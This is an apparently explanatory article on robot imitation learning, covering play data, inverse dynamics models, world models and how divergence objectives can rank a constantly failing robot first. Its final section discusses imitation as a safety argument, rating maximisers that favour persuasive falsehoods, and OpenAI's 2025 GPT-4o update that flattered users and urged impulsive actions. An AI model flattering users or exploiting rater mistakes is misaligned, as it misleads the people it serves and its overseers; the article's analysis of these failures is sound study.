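The first term rewards codes that help the decoder predict the actions, such as different codes for passing the box on the left and on the right. The KL divergence trains the proposer to give high probability to the codes that the recogniser produces. In a rollout, the proposer has to supply the code because the recogniser needs the whole window, which doesn't exist yet when the robot starts to act. The decoder follows that code for 32 steps, or about a second, and then the proposer supplies a new one.

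Lynch and colleagues kept β below 1 so that the decoder would not ignore the code. They acknowledge that a single bell curve may be too simple for the proposer. If the codes for the two routes lie far apart, a bell curve that covers both also covers the codes between them, which may not correspond to any route.

### What the 2019 experiment found

The researchers compared one Play-LMP policy with 18 behaviour-cloning policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of a single task. When the policies received the true positions of all objects instead of camera images, Play-LMP succeeded in 85.5% of attempts and the behaviour-cloning policies in 70.3%. In this setting, Play-LMP learned from up to three hours of play, and the behaviour-cloning policies learned from 90 minutes of demonstrations. Play-LMP still reached 71.8% with only 30 minutes of play, so the extra recording time doesn't explain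 why play could compete with demonstrations.

Play also made the policies more robust. When the researchers moved the gripper's starting position, the specialists' success rate fell quickly, while that of the play-trained policies fell less. In one rollout, Play-LMP closed a sliding door on its third attempt. The researchers suggest that play teaches such retries because an operator who drops a block often immediately picks it up again, but they give only examples of retries, not a count.

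All training and testing took place at the same simulated desk, so the experiment doesn't show whether play in one room prepares a robot for another. The method also assumes that the operator doesn't spend nearly all her time on one object. A goal state specifies only the result, so it can show an open drawer but not that the operator wants it opened slowly. An engineer who chose imitation to preserve how a person does something loses part of that information when a single final state defines the task.

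### Hindsight also copies poor routes

Even a policy that represents every route perfectly may use a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the ideal hindsight policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\pi_{\text{play}}(a\mid s)\,P(g\mid s,a)}{\sum_b\pi_{\text{play}}(b\mid s)\,P(g\mid s,b)}$$

Here π_play(a|s) is how often the operator takes action *a* during play, and P(g|s,a) is the probability that the goal follows. Suppose she shoves the cup 90% of the time and lifts it 10% of the time. A shove leaves it on the marked spot 20% of the time, and a lift does so 90% of the time. Among windows that end on the marked spot, two-thirds contain a shove, since 0.9 × 0.2 is twice 0.1 × 0.9. The hindsight policy therefore shoves two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 43% of attempts, whereas always lifting would succeed in 90%.

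Later methods changed both the goals and how the policy uses the data. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal by the object alone, such as the final angle of a cube in a robot hand. The policy then doesn't have to return the fingers to where they were at the end of the window. More windows also count as examples of the same goal, though this increases the number of routes between two states.

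Their main method uses play to train a *world model*, which predicts the result of a proposed action. A separate policy, cloned from human play without goals, proposes 1,024 short action sequences. The world model predicts where each would leave the cube, and the robot executes the first part of the best one before planning again. In the cup example, this planner would choose the lift even though the operator usually shoved.

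The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the cube came within a given angle of its target (0.4 radians is about 23 degrees). In simulation, the cube always started more than 90 degrees from the target.

| Method | Setting | Within 0.4 rad | Within 0.6 rad | Within 0.8 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play policy without a goal | Simulation | 15.6 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Hindsight cloning | Simulation | 25.8 | 53.9 | 71.9 |
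| Planning with play | Simulation | 72.7 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| Random rotation at the same speed | Real-hand comparison | 6.3 | 11.4 | 17.5 |
| Play policy without a goal | Real hand | 20.9 | 38.3 | 54.1 |
| Planning with play | Real hand | 68.6 | 90.0 | 97.1 |

Hindsight cloning and planning learned from the same 701,000 recorded steps, so planning made much better use of the data. The two were compared only in simulation, and He and colleagues call their hardware results provisional. At a tolerance of 0.4 radians, reinforcement learning with a task-specific reward failed completely with the same number of steps. After 344 million steps it reached 86.7% success, better than planning.

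### A robot that has only pushed things

In the 2019 list's example, the robot learns what its actions do by exploring, then has to reproduce a human behaviour whose states it never reached. The same problem can arise with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the command that led from one observation to the next. An engineer trains the model on robot play, then uses it to infer the missing robot commands in a recording of a human, and the policy learns to copy those commands. They may be wrong where the recording contains states that the robot never reached during play.

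Consider a gripper that receives a target distance between its fingers, *u*. If an object of thickness *h* is between them, the distance it actually reaches is

$$w=\max(u,h)$$

During random pushes the fingers hold nothing, so *h* is zero and *w* always equals *u*. The inverse model learns that the command equals the observed distance, and its error on new pushes is zero. It then receives a recording in which the fingers grip a cup by its 12 mm thick handle and lift it. The fingers stop at 12 mm, so the model infers a command of 12 mm. On the robot, that command brings the fingers into contact with the handle without squeezing it, and the cup stays on the table. An operator would have commanded perhaps 6 mm, which the fingers can't reach, and the resulting pressure would have held the cup.

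The model's held-out error doesn't reveal the problem if the held-out data are also random pushes. A larger network can't recover the missing information either, because every command from 0 to 12 mm produces the same finger distance. More random play helps only if it includes grasps. A grasp might require the gripper to be within 5 mm of the right point in each direction, in a workspace of 50 by 50 by 30 centimetres. A randomly placed gripper would meet this condition once in 75,000 attempts on average, even if its angle didn't matter. At one attempt every five seconds, that would take about 104 hours.

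Inverse models work better when the exploration data resembles the task. The model Takahashi and colleagues used for their feasibility scores only had to recover free arm movements, which random paths cover well. Before using a model on human recordings, an engineer can test it by teleoperating a few careful grasps, hiding the commands from the model, and comparing its predictions with the commands the operator sent, especially around contact, where errors matter most.

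### Alternating between practice and training

Even if the first policy fails, running it can produce useful data. The engineer trains the inverse model on random play, uses it to infer commands for the human recording, and trains a policy on those commands. The robot then runs this policy with some random variation and records what each command did. The engineer adds these recordings to the play data, retrains the inverse model and repeats the cycle. Unlike DAgger, this requires no new labels from the demonstrator, because the robot's log records the command that produced each transition.

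Suppose the gripper holds the cup only if the command is 8 mm or less. The first policy commands 12 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. About 2% of its attempts lift the cup, and the average command in those successful attempts is 7.3 mm. If the retrained model's input includes enough of each attempt to show whether the cup rises, the model can infer a command of about 7.3 mm for the human's lift. The next policy then succeeds in about 65% of attempts, and the one after it in about 83%.

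With a variation of only 0.5 mm, the first policy would almost never lift the cup, so the cycle would produce almost no useful training data. The remedy works only if the policy's mistakes occasionally come close to the human's behaviour. If they don't, the engineer needs a demonstration with recorded commands, or another way to start the robot near the missing states.

### Human video, and what the 38% means

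Videos of people contain many careful grasps but no robot commands. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an inverse model on human and robot video without command labels. The model takes two frames about a second apart and a written instruction, and compresses the change between the frames into a short code. A second network is trained to predict the features of the later frame from the earlier frame and the code, so the code has to carry information about what changed, such as a hand moving towards a handle.

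Their full system, DeFI, also has a forward model that predicts how the scene should develop if the robot follows the instruction. The inverse model infers codes from this prediction, and another network turns the codes into robot commands. This step still requires robot recordings with known commands, because a video doesn't show how hard a gripper should squeeze.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeFI on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot receives five instructions in a row. DeFI completed 4.51 of them on average, compared with 3.92 when trained without human video. Replacing the inverse model with a simple network lowered the average to 3.42.

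The DeFI paper attributes 38% of 200 examined failures to inverse dynamics and the other 62% to wrong predictions by the forward model. In the inverse dynamics failures, the forward model had predicted the future accurately, but the robot still misplaced an object, missed a grasp or collided with something. DeFI completed all five instructions in 81.2% of runs, so if the 200 cases were typical, inverse dynamics errors ended roughly 7% of all runs.

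The percentage also depends on the forward model. If Zhang and colleagues improved only the forward model, the share of failures from inverse dynamics would probably rise. They fine-tuned their inverse model on human teleoperated play, so the study does not show how one trained on robot play would perform. It does show that converting a correct picture of the future into commands can remain difficult even with human data.

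### Systems that generate their own play

Several systems from 2026 avoid random exploration by starting from human behaviour. In *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their system, Tether, ten human demonstrations of each of six tasks. The tasks involve moving a toy pineapple and a bowl between a table and a shelf, or putting the pineapple into the bowl and taking it out.

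Tether finds matching points in the old and new camera images, picks the demonstration with the closest layout and bends its path to fit the new positions. Let d_t be the shift needed at one key point of the path, such as the grasp, and d_{t+1} the shift at the next, such as the release. An action *a* that lies a fraction α of the way between them becomes

$$\tilde a=a+(1-\alpha)d_t+\alpha d_{t+1}$$

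If the bowl is 10 cm further right than in the demonstration but its destination is the same, the gripper's path shifts 10 cm to the right at the grasp, 5 cm halfway and not at all at the release.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, chose the tasks and judged the results. One task could start where another ended, so nobody had to reset the scene after each attempt. In about 26 hours, the robot made 1,946 attempts, of which 1,085 succeeded. People intervened five times, mostly because the bowl had landed upside down. Liang and colleagues then trained a diffusion policy for each task on the successful attempts. These policies did about as well as policies trained on equal numbers of human demonstrations, but required only ten human demonstrations per task instead of 141 to 202.

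He and colleagues began with about 15 minutes of human play. A policy cloned from it played with a cube on a real robot hand for about five hours, and they trained the world model on the recordings. Increasing the robot play from half an hour to five hours reduced the model's average error in predicting the cube's rotation over 50 steps from 35 to 28 degrees. Assuming that the cube didn't move would have given an error of 39 degrees. The predictions are still rough, so replanning every few steps probably matters.

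For *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 30 hours of robot play, with runs of up to eight hours without supervision. A vision-language model proposed instructions, and an already capable vision-language-action model carried them out. Changing the wording often changed how the robot moved, which produced slips, collisions and missed grasps as well as successes. Yin and colleagues used the recordings to train a world model that generates video, not to train a policy directly.

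Robot play had an advantage over human data for training world models to evaluate policies. World models trained on six hours of robot play, human play or human demonstrations predicted successful interactions about equally well. The robot-play model was better at predicting missed grasps, while the demonstration model often predicted success when the real robot failed. Across 18 policies, the success rates predicted by the full robot-play model correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The human-play model predicted policy success least accurately, possibly because people's varied movements differed from those of the policies.

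### Does robot play reach the demonstrator's behaviour?

Tether mostly repeats what its starting policy could do. Its play reached new situations, such as a tilted bowl, and policies trained on the results worked with many more object positions. But every attempt was a warped version of one of the ten demonstrations, so the more than one thousand successful recordings don't show that many different ways of acting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these motions cover a relatively narrow part of the expert's range, and suggest that this may even have made them easier to learn.

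The robot in He et al. achieved much more with planning than with its play policy alone, because planning combined short movements in ways that suited the goal. Each movement still had to come from the play policy. If that policy produces a certain grip once in 10,000 samples, about 90% of sets of 1,024 proposals won't contain it, and the planner can't select it from those sets even with a perfect world model. The variety of movements the play policy produces therefore matters. A version that always gave the same output in the same state had nearly the same held-out error as the diffusion version, but its play covered only 55% of the measured transitions between cube orientations, compared with 84% for the diffusion version.

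Yin and colleagues went furthest beyond the starting behaviour, using reinforcement learning inside their world model to improve a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations. On the real robot, success rose by up to 65%, and the policy learned to scoop up objects in a way the demonstrations hadn't shown. The reinforcement learning maximised a learned measure of progress, so the improvement isn't evidence that the policy moved closer to the demonstrator.

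None of these systems faced the whole problem in the 2019 example, because human demonstrations or play, or a capable pretrained policy, had already brought the robot near useful contact. The robots were also evaluated mainly on whether they completed tasks or reached goals, not on whether they acted as the operator would. An engineer could check for differences from the operator by comparing the play recordings with a few new demonstrations and looking for grips, forces and recoveries that occur only in the demonstrations. If the starting policy never produces one of these, a few demonstrations of it will probably help more than another night of play.

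## What each training objective rewards when exact copying is impossible

When a policy can't match its demonstrator, whatever the reason, the objective partly determines which policy training produces. Every divergence in this section is zero for a perfect copy, but the divergences can rank imperfect policies differently, and some rank a useless one first.

### The block-stacking example

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a human who stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failure almost exactly. Suppose it stacks slowly in a share *q* of its runs and fails in the remaining 1 − *q*. Christiano claims, without giving the calculations, that many natural definitions of the best imitation favour a robot that always fails.

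The simplest definition is the chance that a run by the human and a run by the robot show the same behaviour. The two can agree only when both fail, which has probability 0.05(1 − *q*). This is highest, at 5%, when *q* is zero.

The *reverse KL divergence* takes its average over the robot's behaviour instead of the human's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)=q\ln\frac{q}{0}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.05}$$

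The first term is infinite for any *q* above zero, because the human never stacks slowly. At *q* = 0 the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.00, so only the policy that always fails has a finite divergence.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both sides with their average, m = (π + π_E)/2, and so stays finite:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises steadily from 0.593 nats when the robot always fails (*q* = 0) to 0.658 when it stacks slowly 95% of the time (*q* = 0.95). Generative adversarial imitation learning approximately minimises this divergence, so it also favours failure. If its classifier is trained on equal numbers of human and robot runs, and the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time, a slow stack has no chance of being human and a collapse has a 50% chance. The policy therefore gets more reward by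 failing. Once the robot always fails, a collapse has only a 4.8% chance of being human, but failing still gets more reward than stacking slowly.

Behaviour cloning uses the *forward KL divergence*, from human to policy. This divergence is infinite for every *q* because the robot gives fast stacking zero probability, so it can't rank the policies. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* notes that such zero probabilities can lead to arbitrarily bad results. If the policy instead always keeps a 0.1% probability of fast stacking, the divergence is 6.36 at *q* = 0 and 6.51 at *q* = 0.95. Forward KL doesn't penalise slow stacking itself, but the divergence rises because slow stacking takes probability away from collapses, which occur in the demonstrations.

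*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0.95 for every *q* up to 0.95, and equals *q* above that. If a run is equally likely to come from the human or the robot, the best possible judge who sees only that run is right 97.5% of the time for any *q* up to 0.95. Christiano's claim that constant failure makes the robot hardest to distinguish holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the judge's confidence into account, but not for the share of correct guesses.

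The table collects these results, along with some objectives discussed below. Lower is better except in the first and last rows.

| Objective | Always fails (*q* = 0) | *q* = 0.95 | Best *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the human | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite | 0 |
| Forward KL, fast stacking fixed at 0.1% | 6.36 | 6.51 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.55 | 1.90 | 0 |
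| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | Any up to 0.95 |
| Wasserstein, slow stacking near fast | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Success reward | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* judges imitation under misspecification by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It shows that a sufficiently good estimator could come within a constant factor of the smallest possible distance, however long the task, but that any method based on a sum of per-step penalties incurs a factor that grows with the task's length. In the blocks example, though, the policy with the smallest distance always fails, so a better estimator would only find that policy more reliably.

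### When the human occasionally stacks slowly

Suppose the human stacks slowly once in 1,000 trials, quickly in 949 and not at all in 50. Reverse KL is now finite for every *q*. It is lowest when the robot keeps the human's ratio between the two behaviours it can perform:

$$q=\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.05}\approx 2\%$$

Forward KL gives practically the same answer if the probability of fast stacking is fixed, and so does Jensen–Shannon. The robot can now succeed, but it still fails in 98% of runs.

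The operator could change this by demonstrating differently. If she stacked slowly in half of her successful trials, *q* would rise to about 90%. If she always stacked slowly and still failed 5% of the time, the robot could copy her exactly and succeed in 95% of runs. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this idea into a training method. A human performs the task successfully while trying to look like the AI, the AI is trained to look like the human, and a classifier is trained to tell them apart. The method works only if both can do the task in the same way, so it would fail if the human could only walk and the AI could only crawl.

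### When reverse KL gives a good policy

The failure of reverse KL with the blocks seems to contradict a common recommendation. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recommends reverse KL to make a policy "fail elegantly and safely" if it can't match the expert. In one of the paper's examples, an expert chooses action *a* or *b* with equal probability and never chooses *c*. The learner can always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or follow a mixed policy that sometimes chooses *c*.

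Suppose the mixed policy chooses *a* and *b* 5% of the time each, and *c* the remaining 90%. Its forward KL is ln 10, or 2.30, while the other two policies have an infinite forward KL because each omits an action that the expert takes. Minimizing forward KL therefore selects the mixed policy, which usually does something the expert never did. Reverse KL is ln 2 for always choosing *a* and infinite for the mixed policy, so minimizing it selects one of the expert's own actions. Minimizing Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same result as reverse KL with these numbers, but it selects the mixed policy if that policy chooses *a* and *b* more than 25% of the time each.

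*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also considers reverse KL safer because the policy avoids results very different from the demonstrations. The blocks robot also avoids such results, since its collapses look just like the human's. But the only behaviour it shares with the human is a failure, whereas in Ke and colleagues' example either action is good enough by itself. Reverse KL is therefore a reasonable choice when each demonstrated behaviour would be acceptable even if the robot did nothing else.

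### Distances and rewards that add a judgement

The divergences in all but the last two rows of the table ignore how similar two behaviours are. Under them, stacking the blocks slowly is no closer to stacking them quickly than throwing them across the room is. A *Wasserstein distance* accounts for similarity. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between behaviours, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance between the two behaviours.

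Suppose an engineer sets the distance between fast and slow stacking at 0.1, and the distance from either to a collapse at 1. For *q* up to 0.95, the total cost is

$$0.1q+(0.95-q)=0.95-0.9q$$

The Wasserstein distance falls to 0.095 at *q* = 0.95. Above that, the robot fails less often than the human and the Wasserstein distance rises again, so the policy that minimizes it copies her 5% failure rate. The best *q* is the same for any distance below 1 between slow and fast stacking. If that distance is exactly 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, and all values of *q* up to 0.95 are equally good.

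A poorly chosen distance can again make constant failure the best policy. Suppose the engineer compares runs only by how long they last, and a collapse takes two seconds. A collapse then differs from a fast stack by one second, while a slow stack differs from a fast stack by seven, so the robot scores best by always failing.

Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests matching only the averages of chosen features. If the feature is whether the tower stands, the robot's tower must stand in 95% of runs, as the human's does. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 for a standing tower, its expected reward is *q*, the probability that the tower stands, so the best robot stacks slowly every time and succeeds more often than the human.

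All of these remedies assume that it matters a lot whether the tower stands and little how long the stacking takes. That is probably right for a toy tower. But if the blocks have to be in place before a press closes after five seconds, a slow stack is no better than a collapse. The recordings don't show which case applies, because the human might work at the same speed in either, so someone has to tell the learner.

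### A reward with a KL penalty

An engineer can combine a reward with imitation by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the human. Language-model developers use this form widely, usually with an earlier version of the model in place of π_E. The best policy multiplies each behaviour's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that this training minimises a reverse KL, whereas supervised training on examples minimises a forward one. Here the reverse KL is measured to the reweighted probabilities, not to the human's own.

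With a reward *R* for a standing tower, and a human who stacks slowly once in 1,000 trials, the odds of slow stacking are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{0.001}{0.05}\,e^{R/\beta}$$

For *q* = 0.95 the left side is 19, so e^(R/β) must be 950. The ratio of reward to penalty, R/β, must therefore be ln 950, or about 6.9. A ratio of 4 gives 52% success, 6 gives 89% and 8 gives 98%. The required ratio grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. If the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, the required ratio would be about 16.8. If she never stacked slowly, the penalty would be infinite and no reward could make the robot stack slowly.

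The direction of the KL penalty also matters. Suppose the reference is a clone that stacks slowly in 2% of runs and fails in the other 98%. With a reverse KL penalty, the required ratio hardly changes, at about 6.8. For a forward KL penalty, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best-rewarded strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability once the ratio reaches (1 − ν)/ε, where ν is the strategy's original share. With ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is 19.6, and solving the two-behaviour case directly gives almost the same number.

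The penalty does not guarantee that the policy keeps its variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every behaviour with some probability in the reference keeps some in the optimum, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto one. That is true only in a narrow sense, because at a ratio of 20 the robot would still fail, but only about once in ten million runs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimum itself is often concentrated. According to the paper, its shape depends jointly on the reward, the reference, and the kind and strength of the penalty, and both directions of KL can concentrate the probability when the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as only opposing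 the pull of the reward, so it needs careful tuning.

The concentration is useful in the blocks example because it means fewer collapses, but it would be a problem if the two behaviours were equally useful and the reward happened to favour one slightly.

The formula gives the best policy, but training may not reach it. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that reference policies derived from demonstrations can make learning slow and unstable.

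### Inferring the reward from the demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the policy to maximise it. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, express it as a game:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\;J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)$$

Here J is the expected total reward, and *r* can be any reward in a class the engineer has chosen. Training aims to reduce the largest amount by which the expert could outperform the policy under any of these rewards.

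If the class contains only a reward of 1 for a standing tower, the gap for the blocks robot is 0.95 − *q*, and the robot minimises it by stacking. If the class also contains a reward of 1 given only when the tower stands within five seconds, the worst-case gap is 0.95 whatever the robot does, because it can never earn that second reward. The game then no longer favours stacking over failing. If the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, the worst-case gap equals total variation. The engineer still has to make the judgement about speed, and does so by choosing the class.

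Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example, in which a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the AI can't learn to collect. A classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this classifier chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as the human. The proposed remedy is for the human to inspect what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars.

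Another approach assumes that the human chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so she usually but not always chooses the behaviour with the higher reward. Since she stacks quickly 19 times as often as she fails, the inferred reward for a fast stack exceeds that for a collapse by ln 19, or 2.9. If each behaviour has its own reward, slow stacking gets a lower inferred reward than a collapse, because she could have done it and never did. But if the reward depends only on whether the tower stands, slow stacking gets the same reward as fast stacking, and a robot that maximises this reward stacks every time.

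The human may also be wrong about the task or more erratic than the model assumes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when the reward is transferred to new conditions, these flaws add only the expert's own shortfall to the usual error. But the blocks robot is held back by its own limit, which an accurate reward doesn't remove.

### What a limited learner should practise

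A robot with a suitable reward still has to find a good policy. To shorten the search, some methods start practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show why this can waste effort. In their example, a humanoid learns to dunk a basketball by practising near the rim, but it can't jump that high, so it never uses the skill. It would do better to learn a layup, which is within its ability, as slow stacking is for the blocks robot.

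They use a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues to show that a general solution can't be efficient. In the worst case, a learner that can't represent the expert needs a number of practice steps or questions to the expert that grows exponentially with the task's length, H. GUITAR, the method that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose, therefore depends on an additional condition. At the expert's states, compare the largest improvement that any action could bring with the largest that the learner's own policies could bring. The difference, in the worst case over policies and rewards, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss is at most

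$$H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

where ε is the error of the policy search, |R| the number of candidate rewards and *n* the number of training rounds. More computation shrinks the second and third terms, but not the first. The first term grows linearly with H for a fixed ε_Π, which avoids the quadratic growth possible with behaviour cloning. However, the expert's total reward can't exceed H in this setting, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1.

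According to the theory, practice should start from states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of a similar robot, even a mediocre one, may cover many of those states. In one experiment, GUITAR was the only interactive method that got a simulated four-legged robot through a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. In a milder version, where a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the expert's path, GUITAR learned faster than the other methods, but its advantage was smaller. GUITAR also learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. Behaviour cloning did poorly in all of these tests.

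These comparisons favour GUITAR because the additional states came from the best policy the robot could follow, which an engineer would not normally have. The main experiments therefore show how useful good starting states are, but not how easy they are to obtain. It is also much harder to start a physical robot in the middle of a task than a simulated one.

### Which causes lead to constant failure

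The calculations above treat a whole run as one choice, but behaviour cloning compares single actions. If the recordings contain a human's commands for a three-second stack, the clone will keep sending those commands, the slow arm will lag behind them, and the tower will probably fall on almost every attempt. If the human had teleoperated the arm, it would have limited her speed too, so she would have demonstrated slow stacks.

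**Too little capacity** can produce Christiano's result, but it depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose a small network can copy a collapse perfectly and stacks slightly differently from the human. Let *a* be the share of runs in which it attempts to stack. Under forward KL, the imprecision adds a fixed amount to the penalty for stacking runs, and the best *a* is 95% however large that amount is, as long as it is finite. The robot keeps trying, and how often it succeeds depends on its precision. Under reverse KL, every attempt adds the mismatch *c* to the penalty, which gives

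$$\frac{a}{1-a}=19\,e^{-c}$$

A mismatch of 0.05 nats at each of 100 steps makes *c* equal to 5 and reduces *a* to 11%. At 0.1 nats per step, the robot attempts to stack in fewer than one run in 1,000. Small errors over a long task can therefore make copying the failures the best option.

Too few demonstrations will seldom make a robot fail every time. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a discussion thread about AI systems that copy people, a reply to Christiano argues that the robot's failure to stack blocks arises only with too few samples or a poor approximation of ideal prediction. The proposal in that thread assumes that the learner's set of policies includes the human's, which excludes a robot that is too slow to match the human. A shortage of samples alone would cause constant failure only if the dataset were very unlucky, since the chance that at least half of ten demonstrations are failures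 is below one in 10,000. The robot might learn to fail in a particular arrangement of blocks if its only recording there is a failure, but that should happen in about 5% of arrangements with a single recording. More often, it will stack well in familiar arrangements and do something arbitrary in others.

As with rare grips, missing data does more damage when the engineer later adds a reward, because a clone that never stacks slowly can't learn that slow stacking is rewarded.

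**Poor optimisation** can leave the robot failing even if the objective favours stacking. When a policy learns a success reward from its own runs, the gradient on the log-odds of slow stacking is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). This is tiny when the robot almost never stacks, even though a small increase in *q* would raise the reward. Reaching 50% from a starting rate of 0.1% takes about 18 times as long as from 2%, and from exactly zero the policy never improves. Ke and colleagues had a related problem when they trained policies against a classifier, and solved it by mixing in some of the true reward. Behaviour cloning doesn't have this problem here. If the network can represent stacking, the gradient that moves it towards the human's 95% is largest when it never attempts to stack.

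**Unfamiliar states** can bring the failure rate close to 100% even if the objective doesn't favour failing. If the policy makes an unrecoverable mistake at 1% of steps, it fails in 95% of runs that last 300 steps. The recordings may make this worse, because a leaning tower probably appears only in the failed demonstrations. After placing a block slightly off centre, the policy then copies what the human did just before her own towers fell. Recordings of recoveries would help a policy handle unfamiliar states, but they wouldn't help a robot whose objective ranks failing first. A policy that can stop, like the one Goel and colleagues propose, might leave the tower unfinished.

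An engineer can test whether the objective is at fault by writing a simple program that stacks slowly and scoring it under the training objective. If the failing policy scores better, more training on the same objective won't make the robot stack. If the program scores better, the objective already favours stacking, and the engineer should look for the cause in the network, the data or the optimisation.

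## Whether to imitate or to maximise a rating

An engineer can replace an objective that ranks the failing robot first. She can have a person rate the robot's behaviour and train it to raise the rating, instead of training it to resemble the human demonstrator. A rater who sees a tower still standing after ten seconds will prefer it to one that has collapsed. But by making this change, she gives up the main safety argument for imitation.

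### The safety case for a copy

Christiano uses "copycat" to mean an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage, according to *Against mimicry*, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The user wouldn't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world, so the copycat won't either. Nobody has to list the possible catastrophes or write a reward that excludes them. The argument still holds if the copycat uses a planning algorithm, as long as it uses the algorithm only to predict which plan the user would choose.

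The argument fails at its first step if the copy is inexact. Part of the guarantee may survive, depending on the size of the error. Let P_E(B) be the probability that the human causes some bad outcome B in a run, and P_π(B) the probability that the policy does. Then

$$P_\pi(B)\le P_E(B)+\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_E)$$

where TV is the total variation between their behaviours over whole runs. If it is 0.001, the policy causes B in at most one more run per 1,000 than the human does. For the blocks robot it is at least 0.95, so the bound allows almost anything. That robot is harmless because falling blocks are harmless, not because it resembles the human.

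A low training penalty is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that in a share *p* of its runs a policy does something disastrous that the human never does, and that it otherwise matches her exactly. The forward KL divergence, which behaviour cloning minimises, is then −ln(1 − *p*), or about 0.001 when *p* is one in 1,000. This divergence depends only on how much probability the policy takes away from the human's behaviours, so spilling water and starting a fire add the same small amount if they happen equally often.

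An engineer would not always want a guarantee that the robot will do only what the human would do. Stacking the blocks slowly is the best behaviour available to the robot, but the guarantee would exclude it because the human never does it.

### What a maximiser can find

Christiano's fallback is to maximise either outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but still wants to fix direct imitation because maximisation has problems of its own.

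Raters make mistakes, and a system that maximises their ratings favours answers they wrongly rate highly. Even if such answers are rare, it can submit them often. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the answers a person might write contains a falsehood so persuasive that raters prefer it to every good answer. An exact copy of the person gives such an answer once in 10,000 times. A system that uses that copy to draft 10,000 answers and submits the one with the highest rating gives a persuasive falsehood 63% of the time.

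OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

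According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests revealed a problem with the update. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI didn't test specifically for excessive agreeableness and released the update because the other results were positive.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, because several training changes interacted and ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse. It does show that starting with imitation doesn't prevent flattery. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as quoted by Willison, explains that OpenAI first trains its models on ideal responses written by humans. The later rewards still moved the model away from what those writers would have endorsed.

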